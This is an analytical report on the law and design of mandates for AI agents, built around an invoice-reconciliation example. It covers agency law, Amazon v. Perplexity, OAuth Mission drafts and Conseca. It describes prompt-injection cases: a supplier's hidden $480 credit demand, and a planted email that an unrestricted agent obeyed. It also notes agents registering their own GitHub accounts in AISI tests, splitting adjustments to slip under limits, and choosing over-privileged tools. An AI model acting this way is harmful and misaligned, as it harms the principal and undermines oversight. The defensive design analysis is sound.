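- **Reporting:** She must pass on facts that she has reason to know the company would want. The manager asked to hear of any discrepancy of $500 or more, so silence about this one is a breach, and would be even if she had posted nothing.

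### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software is not a person and can't give legal consent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's official commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unforeseen ways.

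The term "electronic agent" in US statutes can be misleading. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic messages without review by an individual. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 forbids courts to reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

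These statutes prevent a company from escaping a contract merely because no human looked at it. They don't impose duties on the software, and the official comments to the 1999 act describe an electronic agent as a tool. The drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset limits, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The proviso in the federal act also leaves courts to decide the harder question of whether a particular action is attributable to the company.

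If the AI agent posts the $700 adjustment, the likely starting point is that the company posted it using a tool. The supplier's knowledge would probably still matter, because the ordinary law of mistake gives little help to someone who takes advantage of an obvious error. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

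Ratification is harder to apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a marketing company sent an unlawful text message. The court held that the defendants could not ratify the message, because the sender was neither their agent nor purporting to be one. A strict reading of that holding would prevent a company from ratifying anything its software does. In practice, a court would probably treat a manager's informed decision to keep the adjustment as the company's own act, which would have the same result as ratification.

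The duties have to fall on people and firms. The finance manager is a legal agent of the company, so she owes the company care in choosing the software, setting its limits and reading its reports. If an outside bookkeeping firm runs the AI agent for the company, that firm is the legal agent and owes all four duties. The developer of the AI system owes what its contract with the customer promises and any duties under consumer or product law. This is much less than a bookkeeper owes, because software contracts usually limit the seller's liability and seldom promise loyalty.

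### Entering a platform that objects

The supplier and the accounting service were willing to deal with the company's agent, but some online platforms are unwilling to deal with agents. In that case, the user's permission may not be enough. The leading US dispute on this question is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop in a user's logged-in Amazon account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction*, Perplexity argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions.

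Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet, Perplexity's assistant, from customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the company that runs the site.

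The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning, as set out in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), depended on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The user's own browser loads the Amazon page.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
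5. The browser carries them out, so only the user's computer ever communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity compared this with a browser that fills in a saved address. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the navigation, so the assistant's acts were Perplexity's. The court sided with Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. In the court's view, "whoever" means a person, and the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also noted that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

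The court decided only that Amazon had probably sued the wrong party under this statute, not that a user's permission overrides a platform's objection. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result but stresses how narrow it is. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, left other claims against Perplexity open, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. In comments on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for those users, who have agreed to the terms and are now the ones accessing the site.

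The appeals court rejected Amazon's request for a further review on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, without finding that Perplexity broke the law (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

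Meanwhile, Amazon relied on its terms against another agent when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. It told shoppers in a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions bind the shopper, although Amazon's complaints were all about Meta. Amazon said that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. It has also written that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", which in token terminology is impersonation, not delegation.

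### The case for a presumption in favour of delegated access

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that if a user is entitled to use a service, there should be a strong presumption that she may use it through an authenticated agent. On their view, the agent only exercises her entitlement, so a platform that blocks the agent blocks her, much as a hospital that ignores a patient's chosen representative ignores the patient. A platform could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overload, but only by the least restrictive means.

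They consider the objection that platforms can already forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This seems right about the agent, but it leaves out the company that sells the agent, which gains from the access and may compete with the platform.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Platforms also say that they own the infrastructure, and US competition law generally imposes no duty to help a rival. They cite costs as well. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human user, and an agent doesn't look at advertisements.

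Pattison and colleagues accept that cost can justify restrictions, but doubt that lost advertising can, because users may already run ad blockers. In reply to the ownership argument, they note that the law protects screen readers, which also come between a user and a site. They want to change competition law and don't claim that current precedent supports them.

The disagreement is about what the customer was entitled to. Amazon can argue that she agreed to terms that exclude unidentified agents, so she had no such access to delegate. Pattison and colleagues would reply that a platform shouldn't be able to define the entitlement that way. Their principle therefore needs new legislation, or at least new limits on terms of service, because agency law doesn't generally oblige outsiders to deal with a representative. German law even lets someone who receives a notice of termination from a representative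 reject it promptly if the representative doesn't produce the original document that proves her power (section 174).

Their presumption also has a condition that favours the platforms. Agents must identify themselves and show that a user has authorized them, though they needn't name a user who could have visited anonymously. Neither Comet nor Muse met this condition, according to Amazon and the courts. An agent that presented a token naming both itself and its user would have a better claim, and Amazon could use the token to distinguish a customer's shopping assistant from a program that copies the whole catalogue.

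### Which rules carry over to software

Power can be separated from duty even when the representative isn't human, and the law makes a similar separation for computer access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database he was authorized to use, in exchange for money. The Supreme Court ruled that people don't violate the anti-hacking act by obtaining information they are allowed to obtain, even for an improper purpose. Any limit on the sergeant's purpose had to come from his duties as a police officer. Likewise, a company can't expect the law on computer access to limit the purposes for which an agent reads its invoices.

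The other rules vary according to whose knowledge or conduct they depend on:

| Rule | What it depends on | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | What the outsider could reasonably believe | Works by analogy, since the outsider can be the same supplier |
| Ratification | A principal who knows the facts | Works in substance, if the manager really reviews the act |
| Asking before departing from instructions, and reporting | Conduct | The company can require the conduct, but the software owes no legal duty |
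| Actual authority | The representative's reasonable belief | Needs a substitute for the belief |
| Loyalty and care | Someone who answers for a breach | The duties fall on people and firms around the agent |
| Liability for acting without authority | A representative who can pay | No equivalent against the software |

The difference in the last row leaves outsiders worse off. Under section 179 of the German Civil Code, a supplier who deals with a representative without authority can generally claim against the representative if the principal refuses to approve the contract. US law reaches a similar result by treating the representative as having guaranteed her authority. An AI agent has no assets and nobody can sue it, so unless the company or the developer is liable, the supplier bears the loss. Who pays for a disputed purchase also depends on rules specific to payments. The company can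 stop using a model that ignored its instructions, but it can't count on the threat of dismissal to make the model careful, as it might with a human agent.

Actual authority is harder to classify, because a language model interprets instructions, often well. A court could judge the AI agent's act by how a competent bookkeeper would have understood the manager's words. But it would have less evidence than it would with a human bookkeeper, who can testify and answer a lawyer's questions about what she thought the manager meant and why. A model's account of itself, like the Replit agent's, is a poor substitute for such testimony, so the court would have to rely mostly on what the manager wrote down before the agent started.

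## What a mandate contains

The finance manager gave her instruction in one sentence: reconcile the third-quarter invoices and post adjustments of less than $500. McGuinness uses the same task as the main example in his July 2026 draft, which adds the Mission to OAuth. In his design the agent first submits a description of the job, called a Mission Intent. For this company it could look like this:

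```json
{
  "goal": "Reconcile third-quarter invoices; correct differences below $500",
  "resources": ["https://api.accounting.example"],
  "constraints": [
    "Only invoices dated July to September 2026",
    "Each adjustment below $500"
  ],
  "success_criteria": [
    "Every invoice is matched or listed as unresolved",
    "Each adjustment cites the invoice behind it"
  ],
  "purpose": "urn:example:purpose:reconcile",
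  "expires_at": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z",
  "controls": {
    "acr": "urn:example:acr:mfa",
    "max_derivations": 200
  }
}
```

The goal, resources and expiry time are compulsory. Of the two controls, one requires the approver to log in with more than a password, and the other limits how many times the server may issue tokens for the job. The authorization server works out specific permissions from this description and, if the approver accepts them, stores everything as a Mission.

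### Principal, agent and purpose

The description doesn't name the principal. The server has to identify the principal itself, because otherwise an agent could claim to work for anyone. McGuinness's stored record has a subject, for whom the agent works, and an approver, who accepted the Mission. If they are different people, the server must check that the approver may approve for the subject. In his invoice example, one user fills both roles, and the record doesn't include the company that the invoices belong to.

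If a mandate doesn't identify its principal, nobody can check whether that principal had the authority to grant. The manager can't authorize adjustments she isn't entitled to make herself. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents recommends this limit, according to *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), a competing draft.

The agent also needs to know whose words count as instructions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on agents that act without being prompted, sets three conditions. An instruction must come from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, tell the agent to act, and call for action now. Any other text is only evidence about the situation. The supplier's hidden demand for a $480 credit fails the first condition. The agent can apply this test only if it has a reliable record of who has authority over it, and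 even then a language model may be fooled.

The mandate must also identify the agent, or any program that obtained the mandate could use it. McGuinness records the agent's OAuth client identifier. Kroehl goes further by requiring the agent to prove its identity to each service by signing a fresh random value, so a stolen copy of the mandate is useless by itself.

McGuinness splits the purpose into two fields. The "goal" field is a sentence for people to read, and the "purpose" field is a code from a list that the company or a registry maintains. With neither field, an auditor who finds forty permitted adjustments can't tell whether they served the job. The agent would also have no guidance where the limits leave it a choice, such as whether to investigate the $120 difference or adjust it away.

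### Permissions, constraints and prohibitions

For the invoice task, the server would derive two permissions, one to read invoices and one to write journal entries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes each kind of access as a dial that, when turned up, gives the manager less to review but lets more go wrong.

Each permission can have constraints for software to check. McGuinness defines five with a fixed meaning: a maximum amount, an earliest and a latest issue date, a tenant (one customer's part of a shared system) and a recipient's internet domain. Fixed meanings let two companies' software compare limits and get the same result about which is narrower.

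The manager said "less than $500" and wants to hear about any discrepancy of $500 or more, but McGuinness's example translates this into a maximum of 500.00, which would normally allow an adjustment of exactly $500. The company should set the maximum to 499.99. The maximum also applies to each action separately, so it doesn't stop the agent from splitting a $2,300 adjustment into five of $460. The draft deliberately leaves running totals to an experimental companion draft, on the principle that every limit it defines should have a named party to enforce it.

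Prohibitions are useful when a permission is broad. The accounting service already refuses anything the mandate doesn't permit, but a broad permission can include actions the company wants to rule out. McGuinness allows a permission for a whole family of actions, such as `invoices.*`, but provides no field for exceptions, so a company that wants to permit everything except deletion has to list the other actions one by one.

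A prohibition can also cover actions that the agent needs no permission from the company to take. In the AISI tests, an agent registered its own GitHub accounts, which its instructions did not forbid. The rule "Do not open accounts in anyone's name" would have made clear to the agent that this was forbidden, although GitHub would not have known about the rule.

### Duration, delegation and approval

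An end date limits how long a forgotten mandate can cause harm. The record in McGuinness's example is dated 15 October and expires on 31 December, which gives the agent eleven weeks for a job that might take four days. He recommends a separate Mission for each task, instead of one that lasts as long as the agent does, so that a break-in exposes only one task.

A mandate should often end with an event rather than on a date. According to Bucci and Lu, a delegation may last for a set time, until a task is complete, or until some condition holds. The invoice task should end when the agent has matched or listed every invoice. For that to end the mandate, someone has to decide who determines that the task is finished and who tells the server.

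A mandate should also specify whether the agent may pass its authority on. If it doesn't, an agent that splits up its work may give a helper all of its authority. McGuinness attaches this right to each permission separately, and a permission without it can't be passed on. In his example, the agent may share read access with other AI agents, up to two steps away, but must post the adjustments itself.

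The record of approval contains the approver, the time, an identifier for the approval and the version of the rules that the server used to derive the permissions. The Mission's current state is the only field in the record that can change afterwards, so the company can show in a dispute which limits the manager accepted. The draft allows only one approver, so a company that requires two signatures has to collect the second elsewhere.

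A signature also doesn't prove that the approver actually made the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the agent drafts its own mandate and the manager only glances at it before approving it, much of the real authority has already moved to the agent.

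### "May", "must not" and "must"

The difference between these words shows up in the log of what an agent did. Take an action *a*, such as emailing a list of adjustments:

- If the agent *may* do *a*, a log that contains *a* and a log that doesn't both comply.
- If it *must not* do *a*, the log shows a violation as soon as *a* appears.
- If it *must* do *a* by Friday, the log shows a violation when Friday ends without *a*.

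Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, defines obligation, prohibition and permission from one operator. If O(*a*) means that *a* is obligatory, then a prohibition of *a* is O(not *a*), and a permission is not-O(not *a*), the absence of a prohibition. Access control reverses this default. A service refuses any action that hasn't been explicitly permitted, so a mandate has to state what the agent may do.

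A service can block a prohibited action, but it can detect a missed duty only afterwards, and only if the duty has a deadline. If an agent must report "at some point", it can always still do so later. The standard logic also includes the rule that anything obligatory is permitted. A mandate that requires the agent to email the manager but gives it no access to email breaks this rule, and the agent can't comply.

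### The duties to report, ask and stop

McGuinness's Mission Intent has no field for obligations. A server must reject unknown fields at the top level, but a company may add its own under `controls`. The manager's three duties could go there, with invented names:

```json
"example_obligations": [
  {
    "must": "ask",
    "whom": "finance-manager-417",
    "when": "a discrepancy is 500.00 USD or more",
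    "until_answered": "leave that invoice unadjusted"
  },
  {
    "must": "report",
    "what": "every adjustment, with its invoice",
    "by": "2026-10-09T16:00:00Z"
  },
  {
    "must": "stop",
    "when": "every invoice is matched or listed as unresolved"
  }
]
```

The report is due an hour before the mandate expires, so that the agent still has the access it needs to compile it. The company can check the report against the accounting service's own log, which would reveal an adjustment missing from the report but not a misleading explanation.

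Here a number determines when the agent must ask, but many doubts don't involve one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that agents should recognise when a technically safe request is still ambiguous in its context, and should then challenge it or ask a person to verify it. No constraint can express that, so the company has to rely on the agent to judge when it is unsure and to be willing to put the question fairly.

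The duty to stop is the easiest to replace with a control, because the server can refuse further tokens. But until the server receives notice that the work is finished, the agent has to stop by itself.

### How earlier policy languages handled duties

Policy languages have long included duties. XACML, an access-control language from the standards organisation OASIS, can specify actions that must accompany a decision as well as actions a user may take. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the policies, from the enforcement point, the software that can allow or block an action before it takes effect. The decision point can return "permit" with an obligation, which a 2024 draft of version 4.0 defines as an operation the enforcement point should perform when it carries out the decision.

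The duty therefore falls on the service's software, not the agent. The accounting service could permit an adjustment on condition that it emails the manager itself, which is more dependable than asking the agent to do it. Under version 3.0, an enforcement point must deny access unless it understands the obligation, according to a message in the OASIS mailing list's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* thread. But the decision point can't tell whether the enforcement point was unable to comply, according to another message on the same list (2012). Also, if the agent finds a $2,300 discrepancy and makes no request, XACML has nothing to attach an obligation to.

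ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, originated in licensing for digital content, and the web standards body W3C adopted it in 2018. Its rules are permissions, prohibitions and duties, and the parties themselves must carry out the duties. A policy can make a duty a condition of a permission or impose it independently. It can also add a further duty for a party that fails to fulfil the first. The company could permit Tuesday's adjustments only after the agent has delivered Monday's list, and require a full review if the list never comes. ODRL only states these terms, so other software has to check whether the agent delivered the list.

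Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's 2004 usage-control model makes duties easier to enforce. Most access-control systems decide once, at the start, but a system using this model can keep checking during use and withdraw access when a requirement is no longer met. Obligations are things the user must do before or during use, such as accepting a licence or keeping a window open. The invoice agent, for example, could be required to keep sending its activity log to the manager's system, and it would lose write access if it stopped.

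Usage can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on. If the service adds each adjustment to a total for the invoice, and that total must stay below $500, it will refuse the second $460 adjustment. The model's core decisions come before or during use, so they don't cover a final report, which arrives when there is no access left to withdraw. The company could still require that report before giving the agent its next mandate.

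### Three designs compared

Kroehl's AAE is a signed document that the agent presents to a service, which evaluates it without asking the company for a decision. The document has three blocks. The mandate block lists permitted actions and should state a purpose, the constraints block sets limits, and the validity block gives the start and end times. A service that doesn't recognise a constraint must reject the document, unless the issuer has marked that constraint as optional.

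An AAE can also contain grants, which attach one of three outcomes to a type of action: allow, hold or forbid. The ranges in a grant accept only whole numbers, so the company would express amounts in cents. It could allow adjustments from 1 to 49,999, hold those from 50,000 to 1,000,000 and forbid deleting suppliers. An adjustment of $2,300 would receive the verdict "pending" and wait for a decision. This resembles a duty to ask, but it applies only when the agent tries to post something.

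A matching prohibition overrides any permission, as under XACML's deny-overrides rule. The service must also ignore any constraints attached to the prohibition, so a company that tries to forbid only adjustments above $10,000 would forbid all adjustments. It should instead leave the large ones out of the other ranges, since the service denies any adjustment that fits no range.

The principal, or someone in a role that the mandate names, can later approve a pending or denied action. Kroehl uses the legal term ratification for this, but his version covers only one transaction and leaves the original verdict in the record. Running the verification service doesn't by itself give a company the power to ratify.

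Dias Ferreira defines a mandate more abstractly, as a record of what the agent is authorized to do for the principal, set by goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal must create it by authorizing the agent and be able to revoke it. These conditions are easy to meet, and even a thermostat setting counts as a minimal mandate. The definition is more useful for explaining how the agent must translate the mandate into its own intentions, its rules about what is permitted and its sense of what matters. "Take care of my travel" might become a plan to book trips, a spending cap and a preference for punctuality, and each can differ from what the principal meant.

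The paper measures the result as agency loss:

*L = V(best authorized action) − V(chosen action)*

*V* is the value of an action under the mandate. Suppose the agent adjusts away the $120 difference when it could have found the missing credit note. Both actions are authorized, but finding the note serves the purpose better, so *L* is positive. An unauthorized $2,300 adjustment doesn't count as a loss, however well it turns out, because the paper scores violations separately. The values would have to come from a benchmark or from the principal's corrections. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well anyone could measure *L* in practice.

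| Part | McGuinness's Mission | Kroehl's AAE | Dias Ferreira's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Required | Recommended | Required, as the source of the mandate |
| Approval | One named approver | Issuer's signature | The principal's own act |
| Purpose | Goal required, purpose code optional | Recommended, for audit logs | Goals |
| Permitted actions | Actions on named resources | List of actions | Scope |
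| Prohibitions | No field | "Forbid" grants | Among the constraints |
| Constraints | Attached to each permission | Separate block, plus limits in grants | Constraints and risk tolerance |
| Obligations | No field | "Hold" covers asking before an action | Not a separate part |
| Duration | End required | Start and end required | Duration, and revocable |
| Delegation | Separate right for each permission | Maximum number of steps | Authority can only shrink along the chain |

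The third column describes a theory rather than a format, so a service can't test its entries. The formats in the first two columns both omit the duties to report and to stop, which matter most when nobody is watching the agent.

### Which fields software tests

An approver who reads "$500" on a consent screen will assume that something stops a larger adjustment. McGuinness warns that showing a limit is different from enforcing it, and recommends that the server make clear which limits are actually in force. His draft sets out who enforces each one:

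| Limit | Who enforces it | If that party is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and actions | A service that reads the detailed permissions in the token | A service that reads only scopes applies the coarser scope |
| Constraints on a permission | A service that understands the particular constraint | A service built for Missions refuses the request; one that reads only scopes ignores the constraint |
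| Maximum number of token issues | The authorization server that issued the Mission | It is always present for its own tokens, but can't count those that another organisation's server issues |

The second row matters most for the manager. If the accounting service can check only scopes, it will accept a $2,300 adjustment even though she approved the Mission with a $500 limit. The company should test the limit with a dummy transaction before relying on it.

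The authorization server enforces the expiry time by refusing to issue tokens after it, and none of its tokens may outlast the Mission. It checks the login requirement once, at approval. The goal and the written constraints influence which permissions the server derives, but after that no software in the core draft compares the agent's actions with them.

The purpose code and success criteria have even less effect. The server shows the criteria to the approver and keeps both fields for audits, but must not use either to derive, widen or gate authority. The agent submits both fields, so if they could unlock more access, a misdirected agent could get it by wording them carefully. A service also can't check a criterion such as "every invoice is matched" without redoing much of the work.

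A drawback of this rule is that success doesn't end the Mission. If the agent finishes on Monday morning, the Mission stays active until Friday unless somebody revokes it. An auditor or a court can still use the recorded fields as evidence of what the manager wanted.

### Why no mandate is complete

The manager could try to cover every situation in advance. Economists call the equivalent agreement a complete contingent contract, which specifies what follows from every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts fall short. Even a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

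Several of these reasons apply to the invoice mandate. The manager can't think of everything, and writing down what she does think of takes time. Some terms are impractical to verify, such as whether the agent searched hard enough for a credit note. She may also leave a gap on purpose because she expects to know more later. If she doesn't yet know how many large discrepancies there are, it makes sense for her to have the agent ask about them and to decide then.

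Their paper argues that reward functions, the scores that developers use to train AI systems, are incomplete for similar reasons. It also notes that a human agent under a contract has interests of her own, whereas an AI system's goals come from its designers. Even so, the system can work against what people want if the specified goal differs from the intended one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly concludes that delegation involves losses even if the agent has no interests of its own.

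Some gaps have a technical remedy. The manager can't list every invoice in advance. For open-ended tasks like hers, McGuinness recommends constraints that apply to every item, such as the customer, the period and the maximum amount. Software can then check each invoice against them.

This doesn't help when the task grows. Suppose the agent discovers on Tuesday that it can't explain twelve discrepancies without the delivery records in the warehouse's system. The mandate's resources don't include that system, although the manager would probably have included it if she had thought of it. Under McGuinness's rules, the agent can't add it, and nobody can edit the approved Mission. His design notes, *Mission Bound OAuth Extensions*, apply the same rule to raising an approved limit, because a Mission edited in place would no longer match what the approver accepted. The manager has to approve a new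 or successor Mission, which adds to the requests that she may start approving by reflex.

In human contracts, courts and customs also fill gaps with implied terms, so nobody buying peas has to specify that they must be edible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the surrounding law and culture. A competent bookkeeper knows without being told that she shouldn't send one supplier's prices to another. Current language models can often infer this too, but a company can't list what a model will treat as implied, and the accounting service has no written term to check.

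The theory of incomplete contracts also concerns who holds residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Someone other than the manager or the agent may hold some of these rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to platforms that can block a user's agent. If the platform has an unconditional veto, users and developers may invest too little in agents, but if users have an unconditional right to delegate, the agent may ignore the costs it imposes on the platform and others. As a compromise, the paper proposes protecting agents that meet verifiable requirements on risk and accountability.

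Within the company, the manager keeps the right to decide on new access, because the agent can't get it without her approval. She also formally has the right to make choices within the existing permissions, but the agent usually makes them. It decides whether to look for the credit note or post the $120 adjustment, and she finds out only if it reports the difference or she checks the entry herself.

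## Turning a request into an approved mandate

The accounting service can't check a request against the manager's instruction to "reconcile the third-quarter invoices". Someone has to translate it into specific permissions, and a mistake can give the agent authority she never meant to grant. In McGuinness's draft, the agent proposes a description of the task, the authorization server derives permissions from it, and the manager approves the permissions.

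### From a proposal to permissions

The agent sends its Mission Intent directly to the authorization server, which replies with a short reference. The manager's browser carries only this reference to the consent page, and the server ignores any other description that arrives through the browser. This prevents tampering in transit, but the agent may still have misread the manager, or text from an earlier job may have misdirected it. McGuinness therefore classes the Mission Intent as untrusted input, which the server must treat as a proposal, not as authority.

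For each resource in the description, the server works out the necessary actions from the goal, the written constraints and the company's policy. It can't add a resource that the agent left out. For the invoice task, McGuinness's example produces two entries. Apart from the fields on delegation, and with the company's own accounting service as the resource, they contain the following:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
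|---|---|---|
| Resource | `https://api.accounting.example` | `https://api.accounting.example` |
| Action | `invoices.read` | `journal-entries.write` |
| Constraint | Only invoices issued from 1 July to 30 September 2026 | At most 500.00 US dollars each time |

The permission to post has no date limit, so the agent could post a $300 entry against a second-quarter invoice, which the manager didn't authorize. The draft's standard date constraints don't obviously help, because they check when a record was issued, and a correction posted in October would have an October date even if the invoice is older. The company would probably have to define its own constraint on the date of the invoice each entry applies to, and the accounting service would have to enforce it.

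### Narrowing a proposal or generating rules from free text

If the agent includes a list of proposed permissions in its description, the server only narrows that list. For example, if the agent proposes to post entries of up to $1,000 but company policy limits agents to $500, the server lowers the maximum to $500 and keeps the rest. Each permission the server produces must be a subset of one the agent proposed. Its resource must lie within the proposed resource, its actions must be among the proposed actions, and every proposed constraint must remain and be at least as strict.

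A server that narrows a request must always derive the same permissions from the same description and policy version. An auditor can therefore repeat the derivation later and compare the results.

Alternatively, a language model can write the permissions from the goal and other free text. The same sentence might produce a maximum of 500.00 on one run and 499.99 on the next, or the model might add access to supplier contacts because reconciling could involve an email. McGuinness permits this method but advises against it where several vendors' systems have to agree. A server that uses it should disclose that its results can vary, and keep the inputs and the policy version so that someone can review them later.

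Narrowing is easier to check, but something must first turn the manager's sentence into the list that the server narrows, and the draft leaves that step out of scope. A language model on the agent's side will often do it, so two runs may submit different lists. Company policy also removes only what agents may never do, so the list can still include permissions the task doesn't need. If policy allows agents to read employees' expense claims and the agent asks to read them, that permission stays on the list even if the task doesn't require it.

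Agents tend to use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

### Rules for invoices that nobody has seen yet

A constraint that applies to every invoice, such as the period in the read entry, also covers invoices that arrive late. If a supplier's September invoice reaches the system on Tuesday, the agent can read it without a new approval. A list of 300 invoice numbers would not have included it, and the manager probably wouldn't have read the list.

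Such a rule is only as reliable as the property it tests. Suppliers write the issue date on their own invoices, so a supplier could make an October invoice fit the rule by dating it 30 September. The company should prefer properties that its own systems set, such as which customer account a record belongs to.

A permission for a family of actions, such as `invoices.*`, also covers any action the accounting firm later adds under that name. McGuinness tells servers to treat such families as high-risk, and the consent page must show that the permission covers everything under the name.

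### Letting a model write the rules from trusted context

If a model does write the rules, the company can still control what the model reads. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system built at Google that works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task. A separate language model receives the task, the documentation of the agent's tools, and whatever context the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files.
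2. For each tool command, this model writes whether the agent may use it, a pattern that the command's details must match, and a reason in plain English. The developer can ask the user to approve these rules.
3. Ordinary code checks every command against the rules. If it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

When the task was to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed the agent to send messages only if they came from the user, went to work addresses, and had "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting emails. The patterns for sending also cover messages that nobody has written yet, although the subject-line pattern checks for the word "urgent" rather than for actual urgency.

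Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the system on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a test with a planted email that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The completion rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the tasks were few and invented and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now very old.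 The comparison between policies is more useful. With rules written for each task, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did under the permissive fixed policy, and the rules blocked an action that the fixed policy allowed.

A rule-writing model that is kept away from untrusted text may lack information it needs. If the manager says "make the corrections listed in the auditor's email", the model can't read the email and has to guess which corrections to allow. The rules also depend on how well the model understands the user's wishes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes this model is safe, and that a misdirected agent can still cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. The five $460 adjustments would be one such series.

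Later designs handle this trade-off differently. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. DRIFT, covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), predicts a sequence of actions but can revise its constraints during the work. Revision would help with the warehouse records that the invoice agent turns out to need on Tuesday. But by then the agent has read a lot of suppliers' text, some of which may have prompted the change.

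Another system, PAuth, derives permissions from separate pieces of a natural-language task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the division into pieces can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may be used to request too broad a piece. Noyan's design in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a maximum set of permissions for each job role, a classifier that reads the context of the task, and a list of prohibited combinations, so it doesn't rely on the task description alone. The list could address the leak in which an agent emails one supplier another's prices, but only if someone had included that combination.

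### Finding the smallest set of permissions for a plan

In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits the tool calls it plans to make, and a separate program finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest set, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available methods (the kinds of call a program can make) are each permitted by several scopes.

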